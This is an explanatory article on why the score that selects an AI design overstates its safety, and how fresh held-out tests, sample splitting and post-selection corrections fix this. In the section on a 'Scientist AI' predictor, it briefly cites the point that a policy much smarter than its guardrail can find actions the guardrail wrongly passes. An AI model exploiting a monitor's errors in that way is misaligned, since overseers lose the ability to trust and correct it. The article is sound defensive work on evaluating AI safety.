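# Validating a chosen AI design on fresh evidence after selection

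## Why the score that picked a design cannot certify it

Validation after selection means testing an option that a search has already chosen, to find out how good it really is. It is needed wherever people measure many options imperfectly and keep the one that looks best. The winner usually comes first partly because it is good and partly because its measurement erred in its favour, so that measurement tends to overstate its quality. Several fields came across this effect separately. Auction theorists call it the winner's curse, management researchers have called it postdecision surprise, and decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on learning treatment rules from data, groups these names together and adds that the effect is an instance of regression to the mean.

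In AI development, the options are candidate designs, which are AI systems or recipes for training and deploying them. The relevant property here is the harm rate, the share of trials in which a design does the harmful thing the developer is worried about. To measure it directly, someone runs a real test, which means building the design, running it many times and counting the harmful outcomes. That is slow, and with a dangerous design it may be unsafe. A developer may therefore score a thousand candidates with a predictor, a model that estimates the harm rate without the real test, and build only the one with the lowest estimate.

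### A predictor that invites a search

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators propose such a predictor, which they call a "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). They argue that building ever more capable AI agents risks an irreversible loss of human control, and they offer the Scientist AI as a safer alternative. It would be non-agentic, meaning that it would pursue no goals in the world and would only explain observations and assign probabilities to statements. They want scientists to use it in ordinary research and developers to use it to filter the actions of untrusted agents. They also want it to help people work out how to build safe agents that surpass human intelligence, if that is possible. The Scientist AI would evaluate an agent's policy (the rule by which the agent picks its actions) during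 training and suggest safer modifications. The full system does not exist yet. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe the work as under way in *The Scientist AI*, an overview from Bengio's organisation LawZero.

None of this is a plan to rank thousands of designs and build the top one. But a system that can estimate the probability of harm from one design can do the same for the next with little extra computation, and a developer who has two estimates will want to compare them. Bengio himself has described a similar danger. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that runs a podcast on AI risk, he considered a policy that developers train separately from the guardrail meant to check it. If the policy is much smarter than the guardrail, he said, it can find actions that the guardrail wrongly passes, since neural networks always make some mistakes. A large enough search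 over designs can find the predictor's mistakes without being smart.

The selection score is the estimate the search used to rank the candidates and pick the winner. Optimism is how much better an estimate makes a design look than it really is. For harm rates, where lower is better, optimism is the true rate minus the estimate. If a design has a selection score of 1% but a true harm rate of 3%, the score's optimism is 2 percentage points.

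### The optimizer's curse

The score that picked a design can overstate its performance on average even when the predictor is unbiased. Unbiased here means that the errors for any given design average out to zero over many repetitions of the scoring. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that a decision maker who takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the best option should expect that option to fall short of its estimate.

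Every design's score can be an unbiased estimate while the winner's score is biased, because the errors in the scores help determine which design wins. If the scoring were repeated, design 212 might win one time and design 740 the next. The score of design 212 is unbiased across all repetitions, including the many in which it comes nowhere near the top. But the developer reads that score as the winner's only in the repetitions where design 212 came first, and in most of those its error was favourable.

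Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof, which carries over to harm rates with the signs reversed. Write h for a true harm rate and s for a score. Let w be the winner, the design with the lowest score, and let b be the design with the lowest true harm rate, whichever that is. Then

h(w) − s(w) ≥ h(b) − s(w) ≥ h(b) − s(b).

The first inequality holds because no design has a lower true rate than b, and the second because no design has a lower score than w. The right-hand side averages to zero over the errors, because the true rates alone determine which design is b, so its score is as unbiased as any other design's. The left-hand side, which is the winner's optimism, therefore averages to zero or more. That average is exactly zero only if the truly best design always wins or ties for first. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution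 or whether the errors of different designs are related.

The size of the winner's optimism is simplest to work out when K designs have the same true harm rate and independent errors drawn from one normal distribution. Every difference between the scores is then luck, and the winner's optimism is the expected value of the largest of K errors. Smith and Winkler's figures, which Ben-Haim reprints, are 0.85 standard deviations for three options and 1.54 for ten. No exact formula exists for general K, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an online reference with code, gives 2.51 for a hundred, and an approximation by Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), (0.2069 ln(ln K) + 0.942)⁴, gives 3.24 for a thousand. Each tenfold increase in the number of designs therefore adds some optimism, but less than the one before.

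The optimism is greatest when the designs are equally good. When their true values differ, the choice depends more on merit and the optimism shrinks, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, they considered three options whose true values lie a fixed distance apart. For a gap of one standard deviation of the errors, they reported that the chosen option's estimate would exceed its true value by an average of 0.22 standard deviations. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to the article, traced that figure to a fault in their simulation and replaced it with 0.54. The estimate is too high by this much on average even though the decision maker picks the truly best option 73% of the time.

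Selection inflates the winning score less when the candidates share errors. A predictor that underestimates every design by the same amount leaves their ranking unchanged. Smith and Winkler illustrated this with two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low. The chosen option's estimate is too high 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but 50% if they are perfectly correlated, the same as without any choosing. A developer whose candidates are all small variations on one recipe may therefore see less inflation than the figures for independent errors imply. That needs evidence, though, because errors that differ between designs can still affect which one is chosen.

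AI companies have also picked the best of many noisy scores in practice. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking based on users' votes between the answers of two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many variants there privately and publish only the best score. The paper counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. If all 27 had been equally good, with independent errors in their ratings, the best rating would have overstated its model's quality by two standard errors on average. The real variants surely differed, and some of the winner's lead would have been real, but we can't tell how much from the published rating alone.

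### One thousand designs

An example shows how the genuine and illusory parts combine. A developer has 1,000 candidate designs whose true harm rates are normally distributed, with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The predictor's score for each design is the true rate plus an error. The errors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point, and they are independent of the true rates and of one another. The developer picks the design with the lowest score.

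Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 1² + 1² = 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 points. Their mean is 5%, the same as that of the true rates. The lowest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations below the mean, or 3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.58 points. The winner's selection score is therefore about 5 − 4.58 = 0.42%.

The winner's 4.58-point lead is the sum of its true advantage over the average design and the error in its score. These two parts are independent and follow the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of the lead, or 2.29 points. The winner therefore does harm in about 5 − 2.29 = 2.71% of trials, more than six times the 0.4% that the predictor gave it.

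The same steps give the result for smaller searches (each figure rounded separately):

| Designs scored | Expected maximum, in standard deviations | Winner's average score | Winner's average true harm rate | Optimism, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.00% | 5.00% | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.82% | 3.91% | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.45% | 3.23% | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.42% | 2.71% | 2.29 |

The true harm rate falls with each row of the table, so the larger search was worth doing. Andrew Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on his statistics blog, stresses that the naive estimate of a decision's value can be too optimistic even when the decision is sensible. In the example, no other way of choosing from the same scores would do better on average. But the developer may not quote the score used to choose the design as an estimate of how well it performs.

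Merit and luck contribute equally to the winner's lead when the true rates and the errors have the same spread. With a better predictor, whose errors have a standard deviation of half a point, merit accounts for four fifths of the lead. The winner then scores about 1.4% and has a true rate of about 2.1%, so halving the errors removes more than two thirds of the optimism. If all the designs were equally harmful, with a true rate of 5%, and the errors had a standard deviation of a full point, the winner would score about 1.8% and none of the apparent improvement would be real. A developer who sees only the candidates' scores, and doesn't know how large the predictor's errors are, cannot tell which of these situations applies.

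The example has a second gap, which is easy to confuse with optimism. The truly best of the 1,000 designs has a harm rate of about 5 − 3.24 = 1.76% on average, roughly a point lower than the true rate of the design the search picks. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on experiments that pick the best of several treatments, distinguishes two forms of the winner's curse. The "selective" one compares the estimate with the true value of the option chosen, and the "global" one compares it with the true value of the best option available. Here the first is 2.29 points and the second about 1.34. Certification concerns only the first, because the developer will deploy the chosen design, not the unknown best one.

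Adding error bars to the score does not solve the problem either. Part of Bengio's answer to the over-optimised policy, in his interview with 80,000 Hours, is that the predictor should report how reliable each estimate is and reject questions on which it is unreliable. That would help against designs on which the predictor is unusually weak, but in the example it is equally reliable on every design. A developer who knows this can put a correct 95% interval of about 2 points either side of any score. The interval contains the true rate 95% of the time for a design picked at random, but in only about a third of searches for the winner. The winner is at least as safe as its score indicates in only about one search in a thousand. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) makes the general point that the usual measures of uncertainty are invalid for machine-learning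 models that practitioners report because they did best.

An exact Bayesian estimate would already include the discount for luck, and Smith and Winkler's own remedy, discussed in a later section, is an adjustment of this kind. The Scientist AI is supposed to give Bayesian probabilities, but a trained network only approximates them. The search selects on whatever error remains, and the developer has to find out the size of that error from outside the predictor.

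The normal distributions are a simplification and are not realistic at the extremes. A harm rate cannot be negative, but under the assumptions above the winner's score falls below zero in nearly one search in five. A real predictor's errors would have a different shape near zero, which would change the exact figures but not the direction of the bias, because the proof does not depend on that shape.

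### What makes evidence fresh

The solution is to measure the winner again with fresh evidence, meaning evidence whose errors are independent of everything that influenced the choice of design. The new results will still be related to the old scores, because both reflect the same true harm rate. Independence requires only that the old scores carry no information about whether the new measurement will be too high or too low. A statistician with the complete record of the search could work out that the winner's true rate is probably near 2.7%. But if the new test is fresh, she still could not predict whether its result will land above or below the true rate, whatever that is.

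A fresh test is therefore unbiased however extensive the search was. If we hold fixed everything the search used, including the scores, the data behind the predictor and the developer's hunches, then the winner is fixed too. The errors of the new test are independent of all that, so they still average to zero for each design, including the winner. This argument doesn't depend on the number of candidates, so it holds for ten million designs as well as for ten. It fails for the selection score because holding the search record fixed also fixes the error in the winner's score, and the search picked the winner partly because that error was favourable.

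Suppose the developer builds the winner and runs 1,000 new trials. The selection score implies about 4 harmful outcomes, but the true average is about 27. The result of any single test will vary around the built design's true rate, and may vary widely if the test is small, but it won't be biased in the design's favour.

The same principle applies to treatment rules learned from data. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) explain in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that, with randomised data, reweighting the real outcomes in a held-out set gives an unbiased estimate of a learned rule's value, provided the rule is statistically independent of that set. Without that independence, the bias returns even when there is only one rule to evaluate. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation* (2026) explains that an optimiser deciding whom to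 treat picks people whose scores are inflated by noise, so an evaluation on the same data overstates the value of treating them. For an AI developer, "everything that influenced the choice" therefore includes the training of each design as well as the comparison between designs, because even a system that was never compared with another can score too well on examples that influenced it.

Evidence is therefore fresh only relative to a particular choice. If a test's result helps to pick a later design, the test is not fresh evidence for that design, even if it was for an earlier one.

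A developer can look for fresh evidence in three places. The first is a held-out test, a set of items or experiments that the developer kept out of the search. It is not fresh if the items, their results or close copies of them reach the people or programs running the search. Even training on data that resemble the test can raise the score substantially. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set drawn from the same source, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

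Experiments that the developer runs after choosing a design do not provide fresh evidence if they reuse a faulty part of the earlier measurement, even though their results did not exist during the search. For example, if an automated grader misses a certain kind of harm, a search that relied on the grader will favour designs that cause that harm, and the grader will miss it again in the new experiments.

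The last source of evidence is a separately trained predictor, which avoids the expense of a real test. Its evidence is not fresh if it tends to be wrong about the same designs as the first predictor, and this can happen even when the two are trained on separate data. Bastani and colleagues constructed cases in which one model is used to pick a treatment rule, a second model trained on a disjoint sample is used to evaluate it, and the evaluation still shows a large benefit that does not exist.

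## Fixing the claim and reserving evidence before the search

A developer can keep held-out evidence fresh only by setting it aside before the search begins. The developer also needs to fix the requirement for the winner before the search, since someone who chooses it after seeing the result can nearly always find one that the winner meets.

### The claim and the pass rule

The usual claim is that a design's harm rate is below a stated limit, say 5%. To make this testable, the developer has to write down what one trial consists of, which outcomes count as harmful, and who or what grades them. The document should also state the highest acceptable probability of a false pass, where a design passes the final test without meeting the requirement.

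These choices together determine the pass rule. Suppose the limit is 5%, the allowed error is 5% and the final test has 5,000 trials. The design then passes if it causes harm in at most 224 of them. A design with a true rate of exactly 5% would cause 250 harms on average, and would cause 224 or fewer slightly less than 5% of the time. A design with an observed rate of 4.8% therefore fails, even though that rate is below the limit. An equivalent rule is to compute a one-sided 95% upper confidence limit, which falls below the true rate in at most 5% of tests, and pass the design if it is below 5%. The rule must also fix the number of trials, because a developer who can stop at any time could stop when the observed rate happens to be low.

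To claim an improvement over the present system, the developer needs fresh trials of both systems. The present system's recorded score may be the selection score from an earlier search, and it may come from easier or harder tasks. A comparison also needs more trials than a single measurement to be equally precise. If the developer divides 5,000 trials equally between the two systems, the standard error of the difference is about twice that of a single rate measured with all 5,000. Running both systems on the same tasks usually reduces this error, because a hard task tends to be hard for both. Researchers who compare simulated systems give them the same random inputs for this reason, as Hong, Fan and Luo (2020) explain in *Review on Ranking and Selection*.

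The developer should also log every candidate tried, including those abandoned early, along with the data each one used and the results people saw. The pass rule doesn't depend on the number of candidates, since a fresh test is unbiased after a search of any size. But without the log, a reviewer cannot check that the test was fresh, and anyone who reports a score from the search needs the count. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated searches among equally good configurations on 500 test items. The best score exceeded the true score by 1.5 percentage points with three configurations and by 4.0 with fifty. When one system had fifty tries and an equally good rival had three, the first scored higher in 94% of the simulations.

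### What freezing covers

A design is frozen if, before the final test begins, the developer has fixed everything about it that could affect the result. For a language model, this means the weights, the system prompt, the sampling settings, the tools the model can call and its permissions when calling them. It also means the safeguards around the model, including the threshold at which a filter blocks an answer. If a filter stops half of all harmful outputs, a system that passes with harm in 4% of trials would do harm in 8% without the filter.

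Small settings also belong on the list. In an experiment on writing code, Zhang and colleagues treated eighteen sampling temperatures, which control how random a model's output is, as eighteen configurations of one model. In another, they had five configurations answer 1,001 law questions ten times each at a temperature of 1.0. For 11.6% of the question-configuration pairs, some answers were right and others were wrong. Freezing should fix the temperature but keep this randomness, so that the trials vary as the deployed system would.

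The deployment setting is easy to overlook because it isn't in any file. Suppose a design does harm in 2% of ordinary requests and 20% of requests from people trying to misuse it. If a tenth of all requests are attempts at misuse, the overall harm rate is 3.8%. If a fifth are, the rate is 5.6%, which exceeds a 5% limit even though the software hasn't changed. The claim therefore has to state the mix of tasks and users for which it holds.

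A developer can make the freeze checkable by recording a cryptographic hash of all the files, a short fingerprint that changes if any file does. A component hosted by another company needs a fixed version, because the host could otherwise update it during the test. Any later change creates a new design, so the developer has to either argue that the old result still applies or test again.

### One model, a recipe or a whole search

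"The design" can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence. The narrowest is one trained model with one set of weights. Repeated trials of that model are enough to estimate its harm rate.

A recipe, meaning the training code, data and settings, yields a somewhat different model on each run because the starting weights and data order are usually random. A developer who plans to retrain every few months needs a claim about the recipe, and trials of a single model provide little evidence about it. Suppose that models from one recipe have an average harm rate of 4%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between training runs. Running 5,000 trials on one model estimates that model's harm rate with a standard error of 0.28 points. As an estimate of the recipe's average, the same result has a standard error of 1.04 points, and more trials of that model could never bring it below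 1. Splitting the 5,000 trials evenly across models from five training runs would reduce the standard error to 0.53 points.

The broadest object is the whole search procedure, which matters to a developer who will repeat the search for each new base model. Zhang and colleagues define this target for systems that tune a language model's prompts automatically. They call a deployable configuration an artifact, and they call the program that searches for one a tuner. Write D for the sample of tasks that the tuner uses, B for its budget and â(B, D) for the artifact it returns. If μ(W, a) is the expected score of artifact a on a task W, the performance of the procedure is

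θ(B) = E[μ(W, â(B, D))],

where W is a new task and the average runs over new tasks, new samples D and the tuner's own randomness. It is the score to expect from running the tuner again and deploying whatever comes out. The score of the winning artifact, by contrast, concerns one configuration from one run.

The SIREN method starts after the tuner has finished. The developer freezes a shortlist of artifacts and takes a pool of tasks that the tuner never used. SIREN splits the pool at random into two halves, uses the scores on one half to give each artifact a weight, and computes the weighted average of the scores on the other half. It repeats this with ten random splits and averages the results. For the error bars, it randomly reweights the tasks 2,000 times, which captures the noise in both the final scores and the weights without rerunning the tuner.

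Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, using eleven open-weight models, four budgets and two tuners. The tuners were random search, with a shortlist of ten artifacts, and DSPy, a toolkit that optimises prompts, with a shortlist of six. The table compares SIREN with the common practice of reporting the best artifact's score on the whole pool. The reference is the average score that SIREN's own weighting rule would produce over a very large number of splits. The last two columns show how often each method correctly indicated whether tuning had improved on the default prompt, according to the same reference.

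| Questions and tuner | Best score minus reference, in points | SIREN minus reference, in points | Correct verdicts, best score | Correct verdicts, SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

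These gaps reflect real differences between artifacts as well as the winner's curse. With the settings used, an artifact whose accuracy is 10 points higher gets only about 11% more weight, so SIREN's figure is close to a plain average over the shortlist. Much of the best artifact's lead over the reference is therefore a real lead over its rivals. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with a target suited to its own rule, the average error was 0.22 points for the best score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both got 165 of 176 verdicts right. But that comparison treats each artifact's average over the observed questions as its true quality, so it leaves out any luck in those averages. The simulation with equally good configurations is better evidence of optimism. The benchmark results mainly show how much the answer depends on which object the developer means to certify.

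SIREN's guarantee also does not cover the full procedure, since it takes the completed search and its shortlist as given. To see how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues ran one tuner ten times, on five samples of tasks. The weighted shortlist from one run scored 0.47 points below the average score of the artifacts that the repeated runs returned, with a 95% interval from 2.98 below to 1.89 above. This interval is too wide to show that the two scores agree to within a point. A developer who will deploy one frozen model can test that model directly, but certifying a search procedure requires repeating the search.

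### Sample splitting

Statisticians have long set evidence aside, a practice called sample splitting or data splitting. The analyst divides the data at random, then uses one part to choose what to study and only the other part to study it. If the two parts are independent, the second is fresh evidence and ordinary methods remain valid on it, as Rasines and Young (2021) note in *Splitting strategies for post-selection inference*. According to the review *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), the search can even be improvised, with each look at the data suggesting the next. This suits AI development, where nobody can write down in advance how a team will react to its own results.

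Keeping the final test independent of the search requires care in how the data are split. *Methods of Selective Inference for Linear Mixed Models* (2025) deals with data that come in clusters, such as repeated measurements of one patient, and keeps each cluster whole. An AI developer's test prompts can also form clusters. If a hundred prompts are rewordings of one scenario, splitting them at random puts near copies of the search's prompts into the final test.

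Sometimes splitting the data is impossible. *Inference conditional on selection* points out that if an analyst has a single measurement of each option and picks an option by its measurement, the data held back concern only the other options. A developer who trains each recipe once has the same problem with recipes. No number of remaining trials can show how the winning recipe would behave on a second training run.

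The statistician David Cox published the first well-known analysis of data splitting in 1975. His main objection was that two people who split the same data differently can reach different conclusions. In *A note on data splitting with e-values*, Vovk (2020) split simulated datasets a hundred times each and found that, when the effect was of moderate size, whether a dataset gave a statistically significant result depended heavily on the split. Vovk proposes measuring the evidence with e-values, which average at most 1 when there is no effect. An average of e-values from many splits is itself an e-value, so averaging can remove most of the randomness that splitting introduces. A developer who runs new trials after the search is less affected by this problem, because there is no existing dataset to split. A developer who divides a fixed set of test items should draw the split once, before the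 search, and record it.

### How much to hold back

Evidence spent on the search improves the choice, and evidence held back improves the proof. Cox's model makes the trade-off exact. There are m groups with equally large samples and normal errors, and only one group has a mean above zero. The analyst uses a share p of every sample to pick the group with the highest mean, then tests that group on the rest of its own sample. Let Δ be the true effect divided by the standard error from one full sample, and let k be the cutoff of the test. The probability of choosing the right group and also getting a significant result is then

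Φ(Δ√(1−p) − k) × ∫ Φ(v)^(m−1) φ(v − Δ√p) dv,

where φ and Φ are the density and the distribution function of the standard normal. The first factor is the chance that the test succeeds, and the integral is the chance that the search picks the right group. With ten groups, an effect of four standard errors and a 1% significance level, spending 20% of the data on the search gives a 60% chance of the right choice and an 89% chance of proving it. At 40% the chances are 82% and 78%, and at 60% they are 92% and 58%. The products are 0.54, 0.64 and 0.53, so the middle split does best. Using all the data for both steps, with a correction for the number of groups, would give 0.82. Vovk reports that Cox put the efficiency of splitting at about 80% overall and found this encouraging. Other ways to recover some of the loss, known as data carving and data fission, come up in the next section.

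*Statistical inference after variable selection in Cox models* (2026) calls splitting the data in half a frequent default, and *Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research* (2020) cites simulations that support it as a compromise. But the best split depends on the problem. *Optimal Sample Splitting for Observational Studies* (2026) notes that in earlier simulations the test's power varied greatly with the split.

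Cox's analyst throws away the second part of every losing group's sample. An AI developer can avoid this waste by waiting until the search is over and then running new trials only on the winning design. Suppose the developer can run 10,000 real trials and has 100 designs, whose true harm rates have a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. There is no predictor this time, so the search has to use some of the real trials.

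If half of the 10,000 trials go to the search, each of the 100 designs gets 50. The variance of a harm rate measured in 50 trials is 0.05 × 0.95 / 50, or 9.5 squared percentage points, while the variance of the true rates is 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √10.5 ≈ 3.24 points, and the best of 100 leads the average by 2.51 × 3.24 ≈ 8.1 points. On average, only 1/10.5 of that lead, or 0.77 points, comes from a lower true harm rate, so the winner's true rate averages 4.23%. The final test uses the other 5,000 trials and has a standard error of 0.28 points. Adding 1.645 standard errors to 4.23% gives a typical one-sided 95% upper limit of 4.7%.

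| Share spent on search | Search trials per design | Trials left for the winner | Winner's average true rate | Added for uncertainty, in points | Typical upper limit | Upper limit allowing for ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 1,000 | 4.00% | 1.02 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 50 | 5,000 | 4.23% | 0.47 | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10 | 9,000 | 4.64% | 0.36 | 5.0% | 5.3% |

A developer who uses 90% of the trials for the search finds a better design but has too few left to prove that it is better. Using only 10% leaves enough trials to measure the chosen design precisely, but that design is barely better than average. Increasing the final trials from 5,000 to 9,000 lowers the allowance for uncertainty by only a tenth of a point, while the smaller search yields a design that is four tenths of a point worse.

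The last column allows for ties because the normal approximation is too generous. A lead of 8.1 points would give the winner an impossible score of about −3%. About nine of the 100 designs would cause no harm in their 50 trials, and the developer would have to pick one of them at random. With ten trials each, about sixty designs would tie. Allowing for ties raises every limit and shrinks the middle split's advantage. The best share for the search is then around 70%, with a limit of about 4.9%, but anything from 60% to 80% does almost as well.

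These limits are averages, and winners differ from one search to the next. With an even split and a pass limit of 5%, about half of all searches would end in a pass. In roughly three out of ten, the winner actually exceeds 5%, and the test nearly always fails it. In the remaining fifth or so, the winner is good enough but the test can't show that.

### Shortlists

The even split wastes most of its search trials on designs that were never likely to win. Screening avoids this by testing every candidate briefly and using the remaining search trials on the promising ones. Suppose the developer gives each of the 100 designs 20 trials, keeps the best 20, gives each of those another 150 trials and then tests the winner on the remaining 5,000. The search still uses 5,000 trials, but the winner's true rate falls to about 3.9% and the upper limit to about 4.3%, even allowing for ties. A one-step search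 doesn't come close to this result, whatever share of the trials it uses.

A good predictor would let us screen the designs without using any of the real trials. The predictor in the earlier example had errors with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, which is as precise as 475 real trials of each design. The design it ranked best out of 100 had a true rate of 3.23% on average. With all 10,000 trials left for the final test, the upper limit would be about 3.5%. The predictor's optimism about the winner would not bias this result, because the predictor's score is not used to calculate it.

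Statisticians have studied such searches since the 1950s under the name of ranking and selection. Most of their procedures guarantee something different from a low harm rate, namely that the chosen option is probably the best one. Hong and colleagues describe the earliest, which Robert Bechhofer published in 1954. The user names the smallest difference worth detecting, δ, and gives every option

n = 2h²σ² / δ²

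trials, where σ² is the variance of one trial and h is a constant that grows with the number of options and the confidence required. The option with the best average wins. For 100 designs with harm rates near 5%, a δ of 1 point and 95% confidence, h is about 3.05 and n about 8,800. The developer would need 880,000 trials to be confident of finding the best design, and would still have to check that its harm rate was acceptable. Certifying a good design is far cheaper than identifying the best.

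Later procedures allocate trials more selectively. Yosef Rinott's two-stage method of 1978 begins with a small sample of each option to estimate how variable it is, then gives more trials to the more variable ones. Others drop an option as soon as it falls far enough behind. *One-Shot Screening of Simulated Systems for Acceptability* (2026) notes that practitioners often use screening to "clean up" after an exploratory experiment. Its own method can screen for acceptable performance instead of the best, dropping any option if the data are incompatible with that option being acceptable. That is closer to what a safety developer wants from a shortlist, though staying on it means only that the data did not rule the design out.

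These guarantees can fail when the search's own trials are counted towards them. *Challenges in Applying Ranking and Selection After Search* (Eckman and Henderson, 2016) uses a search designed to show how badly they can fail. Whenever the truly best system so far also looked best, the search added an even better one, and otherwise it added a worse one. The final set therefore often contained a best system that didn't look best. With the search data included, Bechhofer's procedure picked the best system in as few as 75% of runs, although it promised 95%, and one shortlisting rule kept the best system in only 50%. Rinott's more cautious method stayed above its promised level.

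Their search had access to the true quality of every system, which no real search has, so these are close to worst cases. Their later paper, *Reusing Search Data in Ranking and Selection* (2018), shows that the cause is more general. When earlier results influence which systems a search tries next, the list of systems carries information about the errors in those results. A developer may still use old trials to help choose among the finalists, at the risk of a poorer choice, but has to leave them out of the final test.

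## Correcting the winner's score instead of testing again

Fresh trials cost money, and a developer may not want to build a dangerous design just to count its harmful outcomes. The developer can instead keep the selection score and correct it for the search. Statisticians have devised several such corrections, all of which rely on assumptions about the predictor's errors instead of new evidence. In the running example, the winner scores 0.42% on average but causes harm in 2.71% of trials. The corrections give upper limits on its harm rate ranging from just under 4% to more than 10%.

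### Limits that hold for every candidate at once

The simplest correction is to compute an upper limit for every candidate, with margins wide enough that all the limits are probably right together. The winner's limit is then probably right too, however the developer picked the winner. Suppose there are m candidates, and their scores s_k have unbiased normal errors with standard deviation σ. The limits are

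U_k = s_k + σ z(1 − α/m),

where α is the allowed probability of error and z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Each limit fails with probability α/m, so the chance that any of them fails is at most α. Statisticians call this the Bonferroni correction.

A 95% limit would add 1.645 standard deviations for a single design named in advance, but it adds 3.89 for 1,000 designs. This puts the winner's limit at 0.42 + 3.89 ≈ 4.3%, so the developer could certify the winner as below 5% without new trials. About 500 fresh trials of the winner would on average give the same limit, and 1,000 would lower it to about 3.7%.

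The margin grows slowly with the size of the search, from 2.58 points for ten designs to 3.29 for a hundred. The winner's score falls faster than the margin grows, so the limit drops from 5.4% for ten designs to 4.7% for a hundred and 4.3% for a thousand. But m has to count every design the search could have scored, which in an adaptive search may be far more than it did score. For a million possible designs, the margin is 5.3 points and the winner no longer passes.

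The Bonferroni correction works however the errors of different designs are related, but the margin depends on the size of those errors. If σ were 1.5 points instead of 1, the margin would have to be 5.8 points. The correction also relies on the far tail of the error distribution, since each limit may fail only once in 20,000 times. A developer who has compared the predictor with real tests on a hundred designs knows almost nothing about errors that rare. If the predictor underestimates every design by two points, every limit is also two points too low.

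Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee is an average over all searches, so the intervals can miss more often than the nominal rate when the search picks the wrong candidate. *Inference conditional on selection* simulates a case with one good candidate and many equally mediocre ones. Nominal 90% Bonferroni intervals contained the winner's true value 98% of the time. They always contained it when the good candidate won, but only 81% of the time when a mediocre one won.

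### Conditioning on the win

Under a stricter standard, the limit must be right 95% of the time among the searches that this particular design wins. Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2017) state the principle in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*: "The answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." In their example, scientists test an effect only if its estimate is more than one standard error from zero. The usual 5% test, with a cutoff of 1.96 standard errors, then gives a false positive in 16% of the tests they run on effects that are zero. Raising the cutoff to 2.41 brings the rate back to 5%.

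For the winner of a search, the condition is that its score came in below the runner-up's. Let s be the winner's score, r the runner-up's and h the winner's true rate. If the errors are independent, the probability that a winner with true rate h scores s or lower is

Φ((s − h)/σ) / Φ((r − h)/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The 95% upper limit is the value of h at which this ratio equals 5%. It depends heavily on the gap between the two leading scores. The table gives the limit for a winner that scores 0.42%, next to that of a hybrid method explained below.

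| Runner-up's distance, in points | Conditional limit | Hybrid limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30.4% | 4.8% |
| 0.3 | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 2.4% |

In the running example, the gap is less than 0.3 points in half of all searches and less than 0.1 in about a fifth. The conditional limit beats the Bonferroni limit only when the gap exceeds 0.8 points, which happens in about one search in seven.

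Conditional limits become so high because the method does not account for how unlikely the win was. If the winner's true rate were 10%, it could score below 1% only through an enormous error. But if it did score that low, its score would probably be very close to the runner-up's, about a tenth of a point below on average. A very harmful design would therefore usually win narrowly in the rare searches that it won, so the method cannot rule out such a design after a narrow win.

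Kivaranovic and Leeb (2018), in *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints*, proved that these intervals have infinite expected length whenever the condition bounds the estimate from above or below. Here the runner-up's score bounds the winner's. *Location Characteristics of Conditional Selective Confidence Intervals via Polyhedral Methods* (2025) adds that the interval lies far from the estimate when the result only just passed the selection, and is almost the same as the ordinary interval when it passed easily.

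The hybrid method of Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024), in *Inference on Winners*, prevents the extreme cases. It uses a small part of the allowed error to set simultaneous limits for all candidates, then does the conditional calculation assuming those limits hold. The table assumes that the developer uses half a percentage point of the 5% for the first step. The simultaneous margin is then 4.42 points, so the hybrid limit can never exceed 4.8%. In most searches it comes close to that, which is slightly worse than plain Bonferroni, and it is clearly better only when the winner scores well above the other candidates. The hybrid also does not meet the stricter standard, because it guarantees coverage only on average over the designs that might have won. *Valuing Winners*, by Berman, Zhang and Zhao, reports that the hybrid was too conservative in simulations of experiments with a few treatments.

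Zrnic and Fithian's zoom correction starts from simultaneous intervals but aims to avoid widening the winner's interval to account for candidates that had no real chance of winning. If Δ_j is the difference between candidate j's true value and the best one, the method gives candidate j a margin of r or Δ_j/2, whichever is larger. It uses the smallest r for which the chance of any error exceeding its margin is at most α. Clearly inferior candidates get margins so wide that their errors rarely exceed them, which leaves more of α for the contenders. The true differences are unknown, so the method tests each possible value for the winner against the least favourable set of differences that fits the data.

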